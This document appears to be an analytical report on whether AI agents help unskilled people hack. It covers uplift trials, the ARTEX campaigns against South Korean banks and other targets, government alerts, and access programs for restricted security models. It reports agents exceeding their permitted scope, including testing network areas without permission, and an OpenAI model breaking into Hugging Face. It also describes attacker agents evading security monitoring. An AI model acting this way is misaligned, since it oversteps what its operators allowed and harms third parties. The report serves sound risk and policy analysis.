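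A beginner seems more likely to do what the second participant did, but the trial can't confirm this because even its least experienced participants had worked on real testing projects. Most of the others had tested systems independently for some time. The results show that an agent can make a capable attacker much more productive, but not that it can make a beginner capable. The comparison with the agent alone is also weak because it uses a single run, and another run might have started with the right application.

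AI users also took far more actions outside the area they had permission to test, 505 compared with 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for 87% of these actions. In one case the agent discovered an extra part of the network and tested it without asking, which its instructions didn't allow. Criminals don't have a permitted area to stay within, but a beginner who can't control an agent may attack systems unintentionally.

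### Smaller studies of beginners

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested people more like those RAND was worried about. Its 38 novices chose from simple attack tasks like those an opportunistic beginner might try. They made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Experts had divided each task into steps, so the researchers could give credit for partial progress.

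People with the AI's code got about 0.88 of a step further on average. The likely range was 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the true effect could be trivial or substantial. The group with code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was less clear. It estimated that a random person with the code would beat a random person without it 59% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The likely range was 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks. Both estimates favor people with the code, but the evidence is weaker than the first figure alone suggests.

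Weaker performers gained the most. Among people who tried tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be luck, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next. Still, the result is consistent with the larger gain for novices in RAND's trial.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed an undergraduate who had never tried hacking. The student used an agent tool to work on five capture-the-flag challenges from an Austrian national competition. But the student was one of the paper's two authors and had spent about six years running computer systems. The study had one participant and no control group, so it can't measure uplift, though it can describe how a beginner learns to use an agent.

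Evidence from a larger contest suggests that beginners may use AI badly. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players at a 24-hour university event with newly written challenges. More than half had little or no skill in this kind of contest. All the players could use an AI assistant, and the researchers analyzed their messages to it.

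The players often limited the assistant's performance. Novices tended to give it too little information, and some repeated a request hoping for a better answer. Several agents attempted the same challenges without human help, and the best would have finished second in the contest at a cost of $96.32.

Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of security skill. Players who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot scored competitively, while some with moderate security skill and little AI experience solved few challenges. A few complete beginners used the assistant to learn concepts they lacked and then solved problems they could not otherwise have approached.

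The trial by Yu and colleagues, in which people helped the agent get further, used a different task, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. A capture-the-flag challenge has one goal, and it is clear when the agent has reached it. On a company network, somebody has to decide which weaknesses are worth pursuing and when to try somewhere else. Experienced testers can help with those decisions. Beginners may be better off leaving the agent alone on a simple challenge, but on a network they might not know when it needs help.

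NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, had many more participants. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 teams with AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without them. It also reports that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same contest.

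The contest can't show whether AI helps novices succeed, because nobody randomly assigned teams to use an agent. People who entered with one may already have been better programmers. A team's rank also measures its performance in the contest, not how skilled its members were beforehand.

### Novices in biology

Researchers have run more uplift trials in biology, where they worry that AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. The results depend heavily on whether participants work at a computer or do hands-on laboratory work.

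In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and problems done at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a likely range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where the researchers could make the comparison.

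The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts the novices' accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a big improvement, but they still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, much as the agents did in the capture-the-flag contest.

In the laboratory, the effect was much smaller. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices for eight weeks as they attempted a series of practical tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with only the internet, a difference too small to mean much.

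Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The likely range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step.

This trial shows how a hard task can hide an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and skilled forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and their forecasts of 12% and 27% were also too high. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

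Physical work may change the result for several reasons. A model can explain a technique, but the novice still has to carry it out, and some skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Laboratory mistakes may also take days to show up, whereas a program that fails usually fails immediately.

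Bad advice from the models held the novices back, as did their lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Newer models gave more accurate advice on the same problems. A repeat of the trial with newer models might therefore find a larger effect, even if the novices had no more hands-on skill.

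Hacking is closer to the computer-based tasks, because an agent can carry out most of an attack itself. The laboratory trial is still a reason to be cautious about test scores. AI models were already beating experts on written biology tests in early 2025, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, but researchers couldn't tell from those results how much a beginner would gain in practice. High scores on simulated networks may mislead in the same way if real networks require something the simulations leave out.

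### What a decisive trial would need

A better trial would give current agents to real novices. It should record each person's experience with AI and with computers separately, since the two seem to have different effects. Some participants could use a commercial agent with its safeguards working and others an open-weight model, to show how much the safeguards matter.

The comparison group would need ordinary hacking tools as well as the internet, since few real attackers start without any tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends measuring only what a model adds beyond conventional tools.

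The network would also need people defending it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models have now beaten the hardest network AISI had built, so researchers may soon learn very little from an undefended network. Sperisen and colleagues want tests in which defenders can notice an attack and respond. They warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. One solution would be to have the same defenders face both groups without knowing who has AI. The defenders could also have AI in some rounds, because a trial that gives it only to the attackers will overstate the danger.

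The participants should also have to choose a target. If only a few of the simulated companies held anything valuable, the trial would test whether a beginner can tell when an agent is making useful progress.

Such a trial could be fairly small if agents make a large difference. If 2% of novices succeeded without AI and 10% with it, the trial would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference with about 140 people in each group. If only 4% succeeded with AI, it would again need more than 1,100 in each group.

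Running trials quickly may be harder than making them large. RAND published its results in May 2026, but the models that solved all its challenges were already available a month earlier. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials about every six months, and finds that skilled staff, especially people who can organize a trial well, are scarcer than money.

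## Have attacks by unskilled people become more common?

Trials can show that AI helps beginners, but not how many beginners go on to attack anyone. Counting them requires information about the people behind real attacks, which investigators often lack.

### What counts as evidence

Spies and experienced criminals use AI too, so an attack that involved AI isn't necessarily the work of a novice. How sophisticated an attack looks is also a poor guide to the attacker's skill, because an expert may choose a crude method that is good enough, and an AI harness can make an amateur's break-in look expert.

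Records left behind are better evidence of the attacker's skill. Conversations with an AI model are especially useful, because they can show what the attacker asked for and didn't understand. After an arrest, police may also know the suspect's education and work history.

To show that attacks by unskilled people have become more common, someone would have to count them in the same way before and after AI tools spread, and no company or agency seems to have published such a count. Even a well-documented case shows only that one such attack happened, and unskilled attackers known as "script kiddies" were already breaking into computers in the 1990s.

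### The South Korean banks

The best-documented recent case is the campaign against South Korean financial companies, which ran from late September to early October 2026. CrowdStrike published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the investigators linked all the attacks to one internet address. The server at that address ran ARTEX and had a folder that anyone could open. A file in it led to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held the histories of the attacker's AI sessions.

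In one session, the user typed in personal details that CrowdStrike thinks are probably the attacker's own. AsiaOne reports that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money.

These records fit Meyers' description of an inexperienced attacker. A careful criminal would be unlikely to leave working files open to the public or give an AI tool identifying details. The attacker also seems not to have worked out how to profit. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which relies on reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, says the records contained no specific plan for making money. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude for help finding Korean groups on the messaging app Telegram that trade in stolen data. An established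 data thief would probably already have known some buyers.

Though careless, the attacker had set up servers, installed ARTEX, connected it to a model and kept written instructions for how another AI tool should test a target. CrowdStrike also wrote that the attacker used AI "alongside traditional offensive capabilities," which is hard to reconcile with Meyers' later remark that AI did "all of it." The "inexperienced" attacker may therefore have been new to breaking into banks but not to computers.

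ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for some sessions in Claude Code. Bot Mutiny says it isn't clear which model powered the remaining sessions. Claude Code is a harness that can run other companies' models, so headlines that link Claude to the attacks can mislead.

None of the three known models was under restricted release. The main one had helped experienced testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues, so it plausibly also helped someone with less experience, particularly against weak defenses.

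The defenses were weak. Moon reports that some of the attacks were SQL injections, in which an intruder gets a website to pass commands to its database. Security researchers have written publicly about this kind of flaw since 1998, and web developers have long known how to prevent it. The entry points included a service that let loan brokers check on applications and a system that supported employees' work on mobile devices.

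The reported number of victims varies by source and date. Lee (2026) gives the first counts from three large banks in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, and Coker adds a count from a smaller lender. The FBI gave its own total in November in its alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

| Date of report | Who the count covers | People affected | Source |
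|---|---|---|---|
| October 7 | Shinhan Bank | about 25,000 | Lee |
| October 7 | KB Kookmin Bank | 119 | Lee |
| October 7 | Hana Bank | 89 | Lee |
| October 8 | Yegaram Savings Bank | 40,000 | Coker |
| October 22 | 16 financial companies, according to regulators | about 100,000 | Moon |
| November 13 | South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI | about 67,000 | FBI |

The FBI's total is the most recent but not the largest. The first four counts add up to about 65,000, so the FBI may have relied on early figures. It may also have included only the companies it could link to ARTEX. The regulators counted hacking incidents at 16 companies, and more than one attacker may have been responsible.

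The stolen records from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. A fraudster who knows how much someone earns and can borrow can more easily put together a fake loan offer, and on October 6 South Korea's financial regulator warned customers about this kind of scam. The attacker had no plan for selling the data, which may have limited the profits, but customers are still at risk if somebody else gets the records.

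### Earlier attackers with little skill

Some similar cases are older than ARTEX. In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used chatbots to write ransomware. Police reported no damage from it, so the case is weak evidence of harm. It is good evidence of low skill because the information comes from a criminal case rather than a company that sells security.

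In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone in the UK had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written or fixed the most important parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. AI had apparently enabled someone to supply ransomware who would previously have bought it.

The same report described a more famous case, in which one person used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. This case shows that one person could do the work of a team, but it is much weaker evidence about novices because the person may have been an experienced criminal.

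Amazon described a larger campaign in February 2026. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network, in more than 55 countries. Amazon rated the attackers' own skill as low to medium and found that they had used several commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. The attackers got in mostly by trying weak passwords on devices left reachable from the internet. When they met better defenses, they usually failed and moved on.

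Like the Korean bank attacker, they had left their files on a server that anyone could reach. Amazon could judge their skill largely because it could read their plans and notes.

Another case is the French-speaking hacker whom Cisco described as a beginner or intermediate developer. These cases show that people with limited skill now use AI in real attacks, sometimes against hundreds of targets. There are too few cases to show a trend, and the attackers' skill varied. The Tokyo man had no training, whereas someone of "low to medium" skill could probably have carried out some attacks without AI.

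### Skilled groups with the same tools

Experienced attackers began using ARTEX at about the same time as the person who broke into the banks. On October 29, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a China-based group, active since 2021, that was using it. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days.

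| | Bank attacker | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Late September to early October | 11 days from October 17 |
| Main model | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Targets | South Korean financial companies | More than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries |
| Apparent aim | Money | Espionage |
| Known result | Theft of customer records | Malware at nine organizations |

The two campaigns used the same harness and models from the same company, but their operators used them differently. Trent describes an operator at Vapor Panda who directed a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they learned, changed course when blocked and avoided machines with security monitoring. In one break-in they used about 1.4 billion tokens on planning alone, far more than most published tests allow. AISI, for example, allowed 100 million tokens for some attempts on its simulated networks.

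The group planted malware at only nine of the 200 organizations it targeted over 11 days, according to figures in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). It may have stolen data from others without planting anything. But an attacker who can try that many organizations so quickly doesn't need a high success rate, and nine successes may be enough for espionage.

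In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the tool, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and the North Korean group Onyx Sleet. Microsoft concluded that the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as surveying networks and attacking passwords and websites.

Another of the six, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese state, used ARTEX in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The Hacker News reports that the group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers, but the FBI wrote that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250. Anyone counting AI-assisted break-ins would get very different totals depending on which account they used.

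Skilled attackers have also used Cairn, the other free harness. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that Google saw it in break-ins at US aerospace companies. Amazon found that Chinese hackers had used it while breaking into several universities in Asia, and that they may have discovered a zero-day with it. If so, Cairn did something in a real attack that used to require rare expertise, though the people running it don't seem to have been beginners.

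Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then using the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. CrowdStrike had concluded that the budget for tokens is the main limit on larger campaigns. Attackers who use stolen keys partly avoid that limit, though organizing such a scheme takes some skill.

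### What the FBI and CISA warned about

The strongest official statement about novices came from the FBI, which said in a November 13 alert that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The FBI had seen malicious use of ARTEX since at least August, in industries including banking, health care, energy and defense.

This describes what the tool makes possible, but the FBI does not estimate how many users are novices. Its two main examples, the Korean bank campaign and the ConnectWise attack by a group with state links, support different conclusions.

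The FBI's figure of less than three hours for some ARTEX attacks probably comes from that group's attacks. The FBI cites the same source for the figure and for the ConnectWise attack, and The Hacker News attributes the figure to Microsoft's account of Storm-0940. The figure is good evidence of how fast a capable group can work with ARTEX, but weak evidence of how fast a beginner would be.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its own alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), on November 30 (Zurier, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, 2026). The alert names ARTEX, Cairn and three similar tools. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

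CISA gave no number, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. The Hacker News points out that the alert also doesn't distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

CISA found that the tools let attackers move faster and try more organizations, but don't change their methods or the vulnerabilities they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar warnings about familiar attacks. These findings support the view that AI mostly speeds up existing kinds of attack. They don't show whether the attackers are new, because a beginner with ARTEX would also use familiar methods.

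On December 5 the FBI extended its warning beyond ARTEX in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The document describes ARTEX as one example of a broader move toward "largely automated cyberattacks," with campaigns against government and law enforcement since at least October. The FBI advises organizations to have their systems cut off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically, since people may react too slowly.

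The Hacker News notes that in the largely automated campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents. These are the parts of an attack that no published trial has tested with beginners. In the Korean case, an apparently inexperienced attacker did both well enough to steal data from several companies, though choosing targets may have taken little skill, since banks are obvious targets and the attacker had several to try.

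### Did the number of attacks rise?

The available figures suggest that break-ins rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Companies that help breach victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, Greig reports. People in the industry called the surge "Black October," according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

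One of these companies, Sygnia in Israel, reached its limit on October 29. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia's managers realized this when a client in Asia reported a breach. Sygnia was also getting calls from a US company hit by ransomware, a cryptocurrency company and businesses in Europe. But Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) reports that not every security company agrees that the industry is struggling to keep up.

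The number of calls to incident response companies is an imperfect measure of attacks. News about AI hacking may lead companies to check their systems and find break-ins they would otherwise have missed. And if Sygnia turns a victim away, the victim will call a competitor, so several response companies may count the same breach.

Attacks were also rising before ARTEX existed. CrowdStrike (May 2026) reported that break-ins at financial institutions in which a person actively controlled the attack had risen 43% worldwide over two years, or about 20% a year. If breaches in general had been growing at a similar rate, a 30% increase in the autumn would be only slightly above the earlier trend, while a 100% increase would be far above it.

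Even a large increase wouldn't reveal who caused it. In this example, with invented numbers, breaches rise by half in two different ways.

| | Last year | This year, if experienced groups do more | This year, if novices join in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced groups | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Breaches by each group | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Novices | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Breaches by each novice | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total breaches | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

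A response company that sees only the total can't tell these two cases apart. Vapor Panda's campaign makes the first seem quite possible, since a few experienced groups working at that pace could cause a large increase without any new attackers. The second would be more worrying in the long run, because police would have 250 more people to find.

The News International also reports that the surge left ransomware gangs overloaded. This fits the argument by Hughes and colleagues that criminal businesses run into bottlenecks after the break-in. A gang with more victims than it can negotiate with may have used AI to attack faster or may have gained many new partners, and only its own records would show which.

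Financial losses are an even less useful measure of how common amateur attacks are. The FBI normally publishes its yearly figures on internet crime the following spring, so its total for 2026 isn't out yet, and most of that total will probably have little to do with hacking. In 2024, about 83% of the $16.6 billion in reported losses came from fraud, such as fake investments. Large thefts by skilled groups can also hide changes in the losses caused by amateurs. CrowdStrike reported in May that North Korean hackers had stolen billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025, which is more than a great many amateurs are likely to take by stealing a few thousand customer records each.

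Attacks seem to have become more common in late 2026, and AI probably contributed, since CISA found AI tools in many cases. No public figures separate attacks by novices from other attacks.

### Which attackers get noticed

Most of what the public knows about these attackers comes from companies that sell protection against them, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which stand to gain if customers worry about AI-assisted hackers. Their findings may still be accurate, and CrowdStrike's reports contain details that other investigators could check. But companies choose which investigations to publish, and a lone amateur who breaks into banks is more newsworthy than a criminal who reuses a stolen password.

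Government warnings are only partly independent of these companies. CISA responded to incidents itself, but the FBI's alert relies heavily on published reports. If Microsoft, the FBI and several newspapers all mention attacks that took less than three hours, they may be describing the same few break-ins.

Amateurs are also easier to catch, so they can be overrepresented among known cases. Investigators learned so much about both the Korean bank attacker and the FortiGate attackers because the attackers had left their files in the open. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of 100 AI-assisted attackers are novices, and that investigators identify half of the novices but only 5% of the others. They would identify 10 novices and 4 experienced attackers, so novices would make up 71% of the known cases despite being only 20% of the attackers.

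Other biases lead to an undercount. A beginner's failed attack usually doesn't prompt an investigation, and a victim who recovers without outside help may never report the break-in. A beginner who removes evidence of the attack, perhaps on a model's advice, may pass for an expert. As harnesses automate more of each attack, investigators will learn less from traces on the victim's network about the person who started it.

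The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 publicly reachable ARTEX control panels between June and late November, most of which first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool. The count shows wide interest in ARTEX, but not whether attacks by unskilled people have become more common. Researchers and professional testers run it too, and a control panel doesn't show its owner's skill.

Outages and breaches can add to the impression of a wave of AI attacks without being evidence of one. In November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft services and systems at several US agencies. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that officials blamed technical faults for most of them, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. Greig lists recent breaches at many other federal bodies, including the Treasury, the courts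 and the FBI. CISA found AI tools at some agencies, but its alert doesn't name them, so it gives no basis for counting any of these breaches as AI-assisted, let alone as attacks by novices.

Incident response companies already see the files that careless attackers leave behind, so they could report each year how many of those attackers needed an AI model's help with basic tasks. The count would miss careful novices, but if it used the same definition every year, it would show whether novices who leave such evidence are becoming more common.

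## Does restricting release keep capabilities from misusers?

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 because it feared the model would be used to mass-produce fake news. It published only the smallest of four versions in February 2019, followed by larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two master's students published their own recreation of the largest version in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. Nobody could tell afterwards whether the delay had prevented any harm.

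OpenAI eventually made GPT-2's files public. Companies that restrict their strongest models today keep the files on servers they control and decide who may use the models and for what. They can watch for misuse and cut off customers.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, so that they could test their own defenses. In June it added 150 more, including power, water, health care and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access too.

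Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes it as the first model to break consistently through the sandboxes of modern browsers and operating systems. A sandbox is a barrier that stops an attacker who has taken over one program from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic was describing its own product, but the model also scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym.

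Over the next few months, Anthropic gave more people access. In August it added Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to its product Claude Security and started a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

Claude Mythos also has a public version, Claude Fable, which is the same model with certain safeguards that Mythos lacks. Since October, people with a paid account have been able to apply for Mythos through a program with three tiers. Each higher tier blocks less security work and requires stricter checks. The table summarizes the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

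| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
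| Main checks | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also staff background checks and evidence of real testing work | Also permission to test such systems, and a review involving the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

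The program checks the person because the request alone often doesn't show whether the use is legitimate. A professional tester and a thief may ask for the same exploit, but the tester has the owner's permission. In-house red teams (employees who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Some of these checks, such as a listing in a public registry, are hard to fake. Others depend on the applicant's honesty. For example, organizations attest to their own security controls. Even a firm that passed every check could employ someone who misuses the model. The limits on the number of users reduce this risk but do not remove it.

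### OpenAI's program

OpenAI gave access to a wider group from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organizations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it added more tiers, and users in the highest could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks.

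GPT-5.4-Cyber can also study a finished program without its source code, the text that programmers write. This could help a hospital check software whose maker won't share the code, or help a thief attack the same software.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's narrower one at the time. A company that picks a few dozen well-known organizations is unlikely to let in a criminal, but it leaves out nearly everyone else with a good reason to use the model. Taking applications from strangers can help many more defenders, but the company then has to spot the applicants who are lying.

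The programs have since become more alike. Anthropic now accepts individuals in its lowest tier, and OpenAI does not approve everyone who applies. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk and intended use among the factors the company considers. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it turns down or how many approved users it later removes for misuse. Those figures would be the most direct evidence of whether the checks work.

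### What the checks cost honest users

Even a fairly accurate safeguard can block more honest people than criminals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a model to help write an exploit, and that 990 of them are testers, students or researchers and 10 are criminals. A filter that blocks 90% of the criminals and 5% of the others will stop 9 criminals and about 50 honest people. Access programs are meant to help those 50, but Anthropic warns that even approved users may have some permitted work blocked.

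Blocking a request can do harm during an emergency. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Wu (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate* that a Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, helped with the investigation. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, a US security college, wrote on the page for SANS's course *SEC536* that safeguards had kept defenders from fighting back. He was advertising an online discussion, so his remark is weak evidence of how much work the safeguards blocked. But the case shows that defenders can switch to an open-weight model, just as attackers can.

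Another drawback is the wait. Two days is quick for an application but slow for a company with an intruder in its network, so a company that wants the model's help in an emergency has to apply beforehand.

Applicants also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its program to let it keep their data, so that it can look for misuse. A bank may therefore leave a record of its unfixed weaknesses with another company, where a thief might find it. Some organizations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in systems they control.

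People with little paperwork are the most likely to be left out. An independent researcher can get Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real, but not Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits. A small testing firm with no public credentials needs at least two certified testers, a year of registration and evidence of recent client work. However skilled its owner, a new one-person business would not qualify by that route.

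Foreign organizations may find it harder to get the highest tier of access because the US government helps review applications. A foreign power company, for example, may not want to describe its weak points to US officials.

Security products can reduce some of these drawbacks. Anthropic lets approved companies build defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. A small clinic could use one to learn which of its systems need repair, without getting a tool for attacking other people's systems. However, the clinic would have to pay for the product and would get only the kinds of help its maker had thought to include.

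### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic expected other models to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By December, they had done so on some tasks but not others.

Rival closed models caught up with Mythos Preview fastest. By July, four publicly released rivals had finished the simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, and GPT-5.6 Sol later beat Mythos Preview's score on ExploitGym. But these tests measured what the models could do with their safeguards off. Ordinary customers got the same models with safeguards on and developers monitoring their use, so criminals gained less than one would expect from the scores.

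Open-weight models matter more for this question because their makers can't monitor how people use them. By November, seven months after Glasswing began, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos Preview at breaking into a small network with no defenders. Open-weight models still lagged at writing exploits, with GLM-5.3 writing two-thirds as many as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym.

By then the leading companies had stronger models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a company that restricts every new model keeps from misusers only the capabilities it gained in the last four to seven months. Lyptus estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 5.7 months. At that rate, open-weight models can complete tasks roughly 40% to 60% as long as the best closed models can. That difference may matter a lot to someone attacking a well-defended bank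 but hardly at all to someone attacking an unpatched web server.

### Other ways to get the ability

Attackers don't always want the best model. Greig reports that the FBI found attackers using ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of capability and low cost, and their lack of visible safeguards.

The price difference between models can be large. Vapor Panda's agents used about 1.4 billion tokens to plan a single break-in. At the prices AISI paid in its tests, this would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. A spy agency can afford either, but at that rate a beginner trying a hundred companies would pay about $1,700 with DeepSeek and $120,000 with Claude.

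This evidence can be read in two ways. Restriction may have worked by forcing attackers to settle for weaker models that fail against good defenses, or it may have made little difference because the weaker models were good enough for the targets attackers chose. *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the first reading some support because it describes ARTEX as popular with people who can't get Anthropic's or OpenAI's security models. The South Korean bank attacks fit the second reading better. To distinguish the two, investigators would need to know how many attacks failed because the attackers lacked a better model, but failed attacks leave the least evidence.

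Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may shorten the lead. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, including the reasoning if the stronger model shows it. This can cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, but the developer still needs a good model to start with and a lot of computing power, and the result isn't an exact copy. The new model may also lack the stronger model's safeguards, since the developer decides which answers to train on.

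In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, the companies got around Anthropic's ordinary sign-up checks. A restricted release makes this harder, because a distiller is easier to detect among 50 known customers. But it protects only the restricted model, and a developer could still distill much of what it needs from the public version, because writing exploits draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming.

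Nobody outside these companies can say how much of open-weight models' progress came from distillation. If most of it did, stricter checks on accounts would lengthen the lead, but they would mainly inconvenience customers if Chinese developers would have made the same progress without distillation.

A criminal can also steal an approved user's access. The attackers who used ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services could steal a defender's key to a less restricted model the same way. Anthropic's rules seem designed to guard against this. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15 it will allow none. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off. A thief who takes over an approved employee's computer might still gain access, though Anthropic could cut off the account.

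### ARTEX after its withdrawal

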